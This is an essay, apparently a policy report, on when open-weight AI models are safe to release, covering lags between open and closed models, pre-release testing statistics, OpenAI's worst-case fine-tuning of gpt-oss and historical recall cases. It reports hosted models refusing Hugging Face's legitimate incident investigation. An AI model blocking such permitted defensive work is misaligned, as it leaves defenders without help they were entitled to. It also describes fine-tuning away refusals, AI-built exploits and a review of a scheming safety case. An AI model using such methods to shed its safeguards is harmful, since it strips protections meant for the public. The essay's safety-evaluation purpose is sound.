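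A lag of four months also doesn't mean that open models will match today's best closed model in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of exploit building, and Z.ai published its weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though this is evidence from only one model and one kind of test.

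These lags mostly measure how long a closed developer can delay public access to a capability by withholding its weights. They are a poor guide for the leading open-weight developer, because its own releases determine the lag. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private in August, attackers would have been limited to Kimi K3, which scored 22 points lower on ExploitBench, until another company published something better. Nobody knows how long that would have taken. The argument that a capability will soon be public anyway is therefore a much weaker justification for release when the leading open-weight developer makes it.

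### From a lag to a working attack

An attacker's real wait can be shorter or longer than the benchmark lag. A state that steals the weights doesn't wait for an open model. A criminal who downloads one on its first day still has to run it, choose a target, get into the network and stay there unnoticed. Commey therefore defines a substitute as adequate only for a specified task. A model that matches a closed rival at finding software flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of Semgrep, made a similar distinction after GLM-5.2 did well in his firm's tests, telling SC Media that open models had not caught up with Mythos's most consequential capabilities.

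The hardware needed to run a model adds to the wait. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At \$3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about \$4,600 a day. A state or a successful ransomware gang can easily pay this, but a teenager can't, and most hospitals wouldn't. Smaller open models need far less hardware. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

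People without the hardware can pay a company to run an open model for them. In AISI's longest tests, one attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because customers who pay for hosted access depend on a host, a very large open model may work much like a closed one for a casual misuser, except that several companies sell access and the misuser can choose the least careful.

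Hardware costs can preserve the original imbalance between attackers and defenders even after a model's weights are published. Sophisticated attackers can use the largest open models immediately, while small defenders wait for a compressed version or a cheap, trustworthy host.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face is the best-known case of a defender who needed open weights. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, it wanted AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers and work out what they had done and which passwords and keys they had exposed.

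Hugging Face's team first tried hosted models, which blocked the work because it meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not name the models, but CBS News identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and completed the analysis. Another advantage, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was that none of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials had to leave the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with its own open models when OpenAI's staff got in touch. Hugging Face, quoted by SC Media, advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an attack.

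This case shows that a host's filters can block a defender when delay does the most harm, but not how often that happens. Nobody ran the same investigation with a different model, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. It is also unclear how quickly the hosts would have made an exception if asked. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but so far nobody has disputed its basic account.

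Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped for a victim, because it had the engineers and machines to run a model with about 750 billion parameters. A small hospital in the same position would have been allowed to download GLM-5.2 but probably couldn't have run it that week.

The investigators needed a good model that would read malicious code, not the most dangerous model in the world, and GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month. The case is strong evidence against withholding every capable model from defenders, but weak evidence that any particular new model must be published. Commey suggests that a host could instead give identified investigators an emergency mode with fewer filters and full logging, or that a defender could keep a vetted copy of a model that the developer never releases to the public. Both would have to be ready before the attack, and small organisations would be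 the most likely to miss out.

### What a few months are worth in cyber defence

Delay is worth more when defenders can use it to remove the weakness that attackers would exploit. Commey's formula for the defenders-first policy gives the probability that a selected defender puts a protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

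Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders finish, and $\tau$ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's starting value for $\mu$ is 2.5, so a defender takes just under five months on average. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the chance of success is 9% for a two-week delay and 55% for a five-month delay. Even if the developer never publishes, the chance is only 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

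Some defenders can do a lot in a few months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the company's improved methods of using them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively.

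Firefox is a favourable case, because Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send updates to its users. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and similar models have made people much faster at discovering flaws, but not at getting them fixed.

AI also makes it easier for attackers to turn published patches into exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them without human help. It also produced 8 full attack chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. By the autumn, an open model could do similar work. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly \$1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

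A defender who needs six months to install a fix may therefore gain nothing from a four-month delay, and could be worse off if the delay leads to many patches being published at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an argument by Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument fits software that one company can update for everyone, while Papadatos's fits old equipment that each hospital has to repair or replace separately.

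### What a few months are worth in biology

Biological defences usually take longer. In the July 2026 post published by Anthropic, Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. If a defence takes three years on average and adversaries find substitutes at the same rate as before, Commey's formula gives a five-month delay an 11% chance of success. That figure is too high, because the formula assumes that some projects finish almost immediately.

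Delay still avoids the harm that would have happened during those months. Suppose an open model would otherwise cause harm at a steady rate for five years. A five-month delay prevents 8% of that harm. If defenders also use those months to remove half the weaknesses the model could exploit, the delay prevents about 54%. Cyber defence may sometimes resemble the second case, while vaccine development looks much more like the first. Other biological defences, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could be faster.

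Short delays are a poor way to manage a serious biological danger, but longer ones could be very valuable. An amateur who wants to make a virus has no state laboratory and may depend entirely on what is public. If no developer published a model that could guide amateurs, they might be delayed for many years. One developer's refusal to publish would delay them only as long as other developers also refused.

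Nobody seems to have measured the open-weight lag in biology as carefully as AISI has for cyber skills, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The near-equal scores of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Kimi on a test of laboratory knowledge suggest that the lag in written knowledge is short, but they don't show how long an amateur would wait for a model that makes a practical difference in the laboratory.

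Delay helps defenders least when testers have missed the capability. Mozilla could use its months with Mythos Preview because it knew the model was good at finding security flaws. If nobody knows that a model can help with a particular virus, nobody will start work on a vaccine during the delay. The delay then helps only if somebody discovers the danger before the weights are released.

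## What tests before release can establish

Nobody prepares for a danger that testers have missed, so a delay before publication is worth much more when the tests are good. In the earlier slow-harm example, the tests had to be good enough to establish that the probability of danger was below 4.8% for hosting a model and below 0.1% for publishing its weights.

### How accurate a test has to be

Suppose that 10% of models like the one in question are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test misses 20 of the dangerous models and passes 810 of the safe ones, so the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

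$$\frac{20}{20+810} \approx 2.4\%$$

That is low enough for hosting, but 24 times too high for publishing the weights.

For a starting probability $p$, a test that catches a share $s$ of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones leaves

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

To meet the threshold for open weights, the test can pass at most one dangerous model for every 1,000 safe ones it passes. It passes 810 safe models, so it can miss at most 0.81 of the 100 dangerous ones and must catch 99.2% of them. For hosting, catching 60% would be enough.

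Reducing false alarms would barely lower the share of dangerous models that a test has to catch. Even a test that never flagged a safe model would have to catch 99.1% of the dangerous ones. The required share depends far more on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing.

| Probability of danger before testing | After a clean result from the 80% test | Share the test must catch before open release |
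|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 0.45% | 95.6% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 91.1% |
| 0.4% | 0.09% | 77.6% |

The bottom row might suit a small model that resembles ones people have used freely for years. The ordinary test is good enough for that model, so a strict threshold doesn't have to stop most open releases. The threshold mainly restricts models near the frontier, for which a starting probability of 0.4% would be hard to defend.

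Showing that a test catches 99.2% of dangerous models would also be very hard. To be 95% confident, a developer would have to run the test on about 370 models that it knew to be dangerous and catch every one. No developer has nearly that many. A developer could instead hide abilities in harmless models and ask testers to find them. This would give a rough figure, but a planted ability may be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

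### Repeating a clean test

If a model keeps failing a task, repeating the test gives more confidence that it rarely succeeds at that task. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on the task is below about 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. After 3,000 straight failures, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

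This 0.1% concerns how often one model completes one task with a particular prompt and set of tools, whereas the 0.1% in the threshold for open weights concerns whether anybody could get dangerous help from the model by any method. Three thousand failures with a poor prompt don't show how the model would perform with a better prompt, on a different task, or after the kind of further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

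Even a success rate of 1% may not be reassuring if an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequence. A model with that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Adding different tests helps more than repeating one. If a model passed three tests, each as accurate as the one above and each likely to miss different dangers, the probability of danger would fall to 0.12%. A fourth would lower it to 0.03%. But real tests tend to miss the same things. If 5% of dangerous models have an ability that no method known to testers can bring out, no number of clean results can lower the probability below 0.55%, which is more than five times the threshold.

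The most valuable extra test is therefore one that covers what the others don't. For open-weight models, an obvious candidate is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model toward misuse to measure what an attacker could get from it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety testing and released them in August. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They note that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates apply to the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

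OpenAI's staff therefore modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost none. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

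OpenAI wanted to know whether any of these versions would reach the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would presumably be below High too. To estimate what publishing gpt-oss would add, the team also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

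OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The last column compares the version trained for biology with the other models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human comparison | Result for modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory instructions | A strong expert scores 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in writing | The experts' most common answers score 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
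| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Experts score about 20% | Above the experts; below o3; no clear difference from the three open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in 52 experiments whose instructions are not online | 12 biologists with PhDs took the same test | Below o3; clearly above the three open models |

The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. Reporting only that score would have made the model look harmless.

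The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, the modified versions scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The hacking tests had two parts. The first was a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The extra training seemed to raise the score slightly on professional-level puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error. The second part had five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where the model had to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on these. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any hacking test, and most did worse.

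The team also tried other ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. So many failures on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

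OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It also considered threat models and safeguards in making that decision.

### Whether OpenAI found the worst case

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons an attacker might do better than they did. Their training set was fairly small and left out some skills, and the software around the model was basic. They also did not try to restore the biology knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

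The hacking result looks less reliable now than it did in 2025. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, so the team was not surprised that more training on hacking made little difference. A year later, Z.ai trained a different model on long tasks and more than doubled its score for building exploits. This shows that one company's best effort in one summer can't be assumed to reveal the most a model can do, though it doesn't prove that gpt-oss had a similar hidden ability.

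Özcan and colleagues make a different complaint in their opinion piece, that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own framework and had no external oversight.

The baseline changed even during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests compared gpt-oss with only one of the three open models. If OpenAI made the same comparison in late 2026, the open models would include GLM-5.3, and a model much more capable than gpt-oss could pass. The High threshold partly addresses this because it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a model. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small steps could take open models to a dangerous level, so developers should consider absolute risk as well.

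The complaint about oversight is right about who made the decision, though outsiders did take part. SecureBio helped run tests and the evaluation organisation METR gave feedback, but neither could have stopped the release.

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse with competitors' models that it had not trained in the same way. This made the study stricter than it needed to be, because it probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added beyond those models. But the margins of error on some tests were several points wide, about as large as many of the differences between models.

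OpenAI's decision seems to have depended at least as much on the comparison with other open models as on evidence that gpt-oss was safe. Under the 2% threshold that applied when attackers had a good substitute, a test would have to catch 84% of dangerous models rather than 99.2%. A serious fine-tuning test might catch that many, though nobody has measured what share such tests catch. A developer whose model is well ahead of every open competitor could run the same test but could not use the easier threshold.

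### Evidence from other open releases

Few developers have reported anything comparable. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests on deliberately modified versions. The developers of six families described, at least briefly, selecting training data for safety, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist modification. The researchers also found no reports of tests on modified versions of the commonly misused image and video generators they checked. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, but users and regulators can't rely on unpublished tests.

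Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Withholding gpt-oss after a bad test result would therefore have had limited effect, because the public would soon have had similar models that nobody was known to have tested in this way.

Outside evaluators have filled part of the gap, but usually after publication. SaferAI, where Papadatos works, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. The Next Web summarized the result by saying that open models had caught up with the frontier on capability but not on safety. That overstates their capability, given the lag that AISI measured on cyber tasks. Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". GLM-5.2's weights had been public for at least a month when the story appeared, so this advice could apply only to later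 models.

The American government's tests of GLM-5.2 also came after its release and did not estimate the worst case. CAISI found that the model might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models did. But CAISI tried only attacks that use prompts, which people running the weights themselves don't need. The result is therefore useful to a business choosing a chatbot but of little use in deciding whether to publish weights.

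A newer release came with much more outside testing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and includes tests that the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular carried out before deployment. Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI says the first figure is the best among comparable open models. That figure still measures the version that the developer released, the weakness Wallace and colleagues saw in earlier reports.

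Tests can also be inconclusive. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged in its intermediate "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim more. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Opus 4.6. If a strict standard for open weights treated an inconclusive result as a pass, developers would have a reason to test badly. Treating it as a failure would block some harmless models, at least until someone assessed them more deeply.

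### Filtering the training data

Before testing, a developer can also make a dangerous ability less likely by removing hazardous material from the model's training data. Unlike a filter on requests, this measure still works after the model is published. Users can't switch it off, because the model never learned the material.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment that the institute ran with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The three groups found that filtering training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Defences added after training are a weak baseline, however, because an attacker can undo them in minutes with a few dozen examples.

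According to Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the experiment, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. It also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker's main difficulty may be finding good material to train on, and nobody has established how hard that is. A state laboratory probably has the material already, while an amateur may not know what to look for.

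OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. But a model can learn a lot from half of a very large collection, so this is weak evidence against removing a subject altogether. Casper and colleagues think the outcome depends on how developers filter the data, which is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

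Filtering has worked best when researchers removed material on a whole scientific field. It has been less effective at making a model durably refuse harmful requests or preventing it from learning about narrower topics. It also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In the same experiment, the model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model with web access could look for such documents itself. It might search badly, as people tend to do in fields they don't know, but Casper and colleagues had found no direct test of this in large models.

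Cyber capabilities are the hardest case for filtering. A developer can leave most virology out of a programming assistant's training data, but not knowledge of how software breaks, because people need it to fix software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely tied to useful ones. The gpt-oss and GLM results also suggest that a model's hacking is often limited by its ability to carry out long tasks, which developers are working hard to improve for ordinary customers.

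Where filtering works, it makes testing easier. If it cut the probability of danger from 10% to 2%, the test before an open release would have to catch 95.6% of dangerous models instead of 99.2%. That is still demanding, but confirming it would take about 70 known dangerous models instead of about 370. The developer has to plan for filtering early, because if tests on the finished model show that the filter failed, the model may have to be trained again from the beginning.

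### Results that outsiders can check

A published test result is hard to interpret when the developer leaves out how it ran the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Their checklist includes questions that bear directly on missed capabilities:

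- Which results would show that the model has the dangerous ability, and which would rule it out?
- Which version of the model did the testers use, with which safeguards active?
- How did they try to bring out its best performance?
- How many times did they run the test, and how uncertain is the score?
- How did human experts or other models do?
- How long did the developer have to interpret the results before release?
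- Did anyone involved disagree with the conclusion?

The gpt-oss study would do well on many of these. It describes its expert comparisons and elicitation attempts and gives margins of error, but it does not name a score that would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights. Z.ai's account of its two-week evaluation of GLM-5.3 would do badly, since Z.ai published no findings from the evaluation.

Publishing some answers could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body instead. They also stress that the standard measures only the quality of the report. A developer could answer every question honestly about a test that was too easy to reveal anything.

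Auditors need more access to judge the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute considers fine-tuning tests a crucial step before an open release and wants auditors to have full access to the model so that they can modify it themselves. An auditor who can only send questions to a hosted version has to rely on the developer's claims about the worst case.

Outside reviewers can also find faults in the argument that connects test results to the decision to release a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, which included losses above \$1 billion.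 The argument also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers pointed out that the company was working to improve some of them without explaining what would make the argument no longer valid.

The work took about four months of one person's time, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. It would still take longer than the two weeks that Z.ai allowed, unless a larger team did it in parallel. Expiry is also a harder problem for open weights, because an argument for publishing them has to hold for as long as people can train the model further, including with methods not yet invented.

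## What recalled products and withdrawn publications show

Drug regulators, carmakers and biologists have also had to decide how much testing is enough before a release, and only some of them can recall what they release. Their experience helps test whether recall limits the harm from a missed danger, and whether societies ask for more evidence where recall is impossible. Both claims are part of the case for a stricter standard for open weights.

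### Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that more than 80 million people had taken it by then.

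The early trials were poorly designed to find this danger. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* finds that the trials gave patients with heart or circulatory disease few opportunities to take part. But in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of older patients prescribed arthritis medicines were also prescribed cardiovascular ones. Merck had mostly tested the drug on people healthier than its eventual users. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it tests an open model only with its refusals in place.

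Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the US Senate that before Vioxx was approved, one of Merck's own studies had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose. Graham worked on drug safety at the FDA and was highly critical of the agency.

A much clearer signal came in June 2000, when the FDA received the results of the VIGOR trial. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* puts the heart attack rate at 0.5% for patients on Vioxx and 0.1% for those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the rates differed because naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group. In April 2002 the label gained a warning about heart attacks, but by Graham's account this didn't change how often doctors prescribed the high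 dose. A placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps finally settled the question when it showed the added risk after 18 months of treatment.

Graham estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of those affected probably died. A study he ran with the health provider Kaiser Permanente gave a lower figure of nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. *Early Identification* suggests 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the risk from a long trial to everyone who ever took the drug.

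Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, and the FDA had the VIGOR results for about 51 of them. If people took the drug at a steady rate, roughly four-fifths of the harm came after the FDA had those results. Graham's range then implies that withdrawing the drug in June 2000 would have prevented 70,000 to 111,000 cases. CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004) reports that Merck's chief executive defended the company's conduct before the Senate. The evidence in 2000 was ambiguous, but a result that might mean tens of thousands of heart attacks seems a good reason to suspend sales and run the missing comparison.

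Graham blamed the delay partly on the standard of proof. Before approval, a company has to show that its drug works. After approval, he said, the FDA treated the drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. He added that the office that had approved the drug also decided whether to act against it. A company that hosts an AI model is in a similar position to that office when it judges warnings about its own product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

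Doctors and patients were also unlikely to notice the problem, since a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other. *Early Identification* estimates that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and that companies or regulators eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious effects that the trials missed. These trials are far longer and more standardised than any test of an AI model, which makes a 0.1% probability of a missed danger look very ambitious.

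### Takata airbags

With Vioxx, the slow part was deciding to withdraw it. With Takata's airbags, carmakers also had to find tens of millions of defective parts. Heat and moisture could degrade the explosive that inflated the bag, so that in a crash the metal housing burst and sprayed fragments at the people in the car. An expert model suggested that the risk rose after roughly six to 25 years, according to BTW Media. A new airbag could therefore pass a sound factory test and still become deadly. (Takata's tests were not all sound. The company admitted giving carmakers false data from about 2000 to 2015.)

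When an airbag ruptured in Alabama in 2004, Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered 3,940 cars. The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

The counts below come from *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*, Claims Journal (2018), Axios (2020) and *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) by Buretta, the independent monitor of the recalls.

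| Date | Under recall in the US | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 46 million | 12.5 million | 27% |
| March 2018 | 50 million | 21 million | 42% |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 36 million | 64% |
| December 2020 | 67 million | 50 million, including some otherwise accounted for | 75% |

By the standards of car recalls, this was a success. Buretta found that recalls of similarly old cars usually stall at around 60%. After that point, registration records gave the wrong contact details for about half of unrepaired vehicles, even when carmakers updated them often, so the carmakers and Buretta's team turned to insurance records, phone calls and home visits. Letters with the logo of the state motor vehicle department roughly tripled the repair rate in Arkansas and Ohio. In the first trial of home visits, 85% of the owners whom canvassers spoke to booked a repair.

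People continued to die while this went on. Buretta counted 18 possible deaths in the United States by December 2020. In a February 2026 *Consumer Alert*, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put the confirmed total at 28, though some of the later confirmations may concern earlier crashes. According to another NHTSA alert, one victim was in a 2006 Ford Ranger already under a "do not drive" warning.

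It is hard to say how many dangerous airbags are left. According to NHTSA, about 98% of the affected vehicles have been repaired (Samilton, 2026, *New Stellantis "do not drive" recall*). But CARFAX, a vehicle-history company, counted more than 6.4 million vehicles with unreplaced airbags in May 2024 (CollisionWeek, 2024). Repairs since then and different ways of counting could each explain part of the difference. Australia's regulator, for example, reported 99.9% completion in 2021, but that figure included cars that were scrapped or stolen and cars whose owners refused the repair or could not be reached (BTW Media).

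The recall clearly saved lives by removing tens of millions of dangerous airbags. But it was slow and incomplete, even though every car had an identification number, the repair was free, and most owners did not want to keep a defective airbag. A developer trying to recall published weights would have none of these advantages with the people it most needed to reach.

### Cane toads and weed-eating insects

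Biologists sometimes release a foreign animal or microbe to control a pest. If it establishes itself, they usually can't remove it. In 1935, Australian sugar researchers imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The researchers had not properly tested whether the toads would control the beetles or how they would affect native wildlife. The government briefly stopped further releases after a retired entomologist objected, then allowed them to resume. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia, where their poison kills native predators that try to eat them.

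Biologists now look much harder for such dangers. In a host-specificity test, they keep the candidate in quarantine, offer it many species other than its target, and record which ones it attacks and whether its young can survive on them. A *Correction* to a paper by Weyl and colleagues describes the evidence for one weevil that eats parthenium, an invasive weed. Australian researchers tested the weevil on 68 other plant species. It was then tested on 38 more or less closely related plants in South Africa and 31 species in Ethiopia, and again in quarantine in Pakistan. Researchers paid special attention to sunflowers, which belong to the same family as the weed.

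The record for biological weed control is good. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 species released against weeds. Of these, 91.6% had no recorded effect on other plants, and only four, or 0.8%, had reduced the populations of other plants. Few projects check carefully for damage afterwards, so some may have gone unnoticed. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* mentions later reviews that also put the share below 1%, and another that suggests some attacks went unreported. These figures exclude the cane toad because it was not released to control weeds.

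It is less certain how much stricter testing contributed to this record. Suckling and Sforza added 147 recently released species to an older catalogue of 365. All four harmful species appear to come from the older group, a rate of about 1.1%. If the newer species were harmful at the same rate, there would still be about a 20% chance of finding no harmful ones among the 147. The newer species have also had less time to do visible damage.

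The reasons the harmful releases went ahead are better evidence for the tests. In 1969, biologists released a weevil in North America to control thistles, after tests showed it was safe for crops. It attacked native thistles too. Suckling and Sforza consider this predictable, but the people approving releases in the 1960s cared much more about crops than wild plants, so they asked too narrow a question. An AI developer can likewise run an excellent test of whether a model helps with known viruses and learn little about whether it helps with modifying them.

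The cactus moth spread to Florida after its release in the Caribbean, where people regarded the local cacti as weeds, so Florida bore the consequences of a decision made on the islands. Countries that disagree about open weights face the same problem, but a model can spread from one country to another in minutes.

Strict testing also has drawbacks. Insects often accept plants in a laboratory that they ignore in the field, so Suckling and Sforza warn that some safe and useful species might never have been released, while the weeds continued to do damage. They still favour releases in general. They accept a 0.8% rate of serious harm because the harm is limited and the benefit is large, but that rate would be far too high for releases that could each start a pandemic.

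Biological control supports the claim that societies ask for more evidence where recall is impossible, but they started asking late. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* says that biologists extended host tests to insects that eat other insects because some of these insects had already harmed native species. Drug testing rules also followed harm, even though regulators can withdraw drugs. Graham notes that the United States began requiring safety tests in 1938, after a medicine made with antifreeze killed about 100 children, and tightened its rules in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own cars and rely on recalls if something goes wrong. Societies seem to base the evidence they require on how severe the harm could be and whether it has already happened at least as much as on whether the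 product can be recalled.

### The hydrogen bomb, DVDs and bird flu

Publishers can't reliably recall information either, but in most democracies they don't have to prove it is safe. Anyone who wants to stop them usually has to show why. This is the strongest precedent against a general rule that irreversible releases need more evidence. One of the best-known exceptions to this practice involves the hydrogen bomb.

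In March 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that a mistaken ban would be a serious loss of freedom, but that allowing publication by mistake could contribute to a nuclear war. His reasoning is close to the argument for a stricter standard for open weights.

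The secret got out anyway. During the case, a researcher found a report with similar information that had been mistakenly placed on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In September, a local newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

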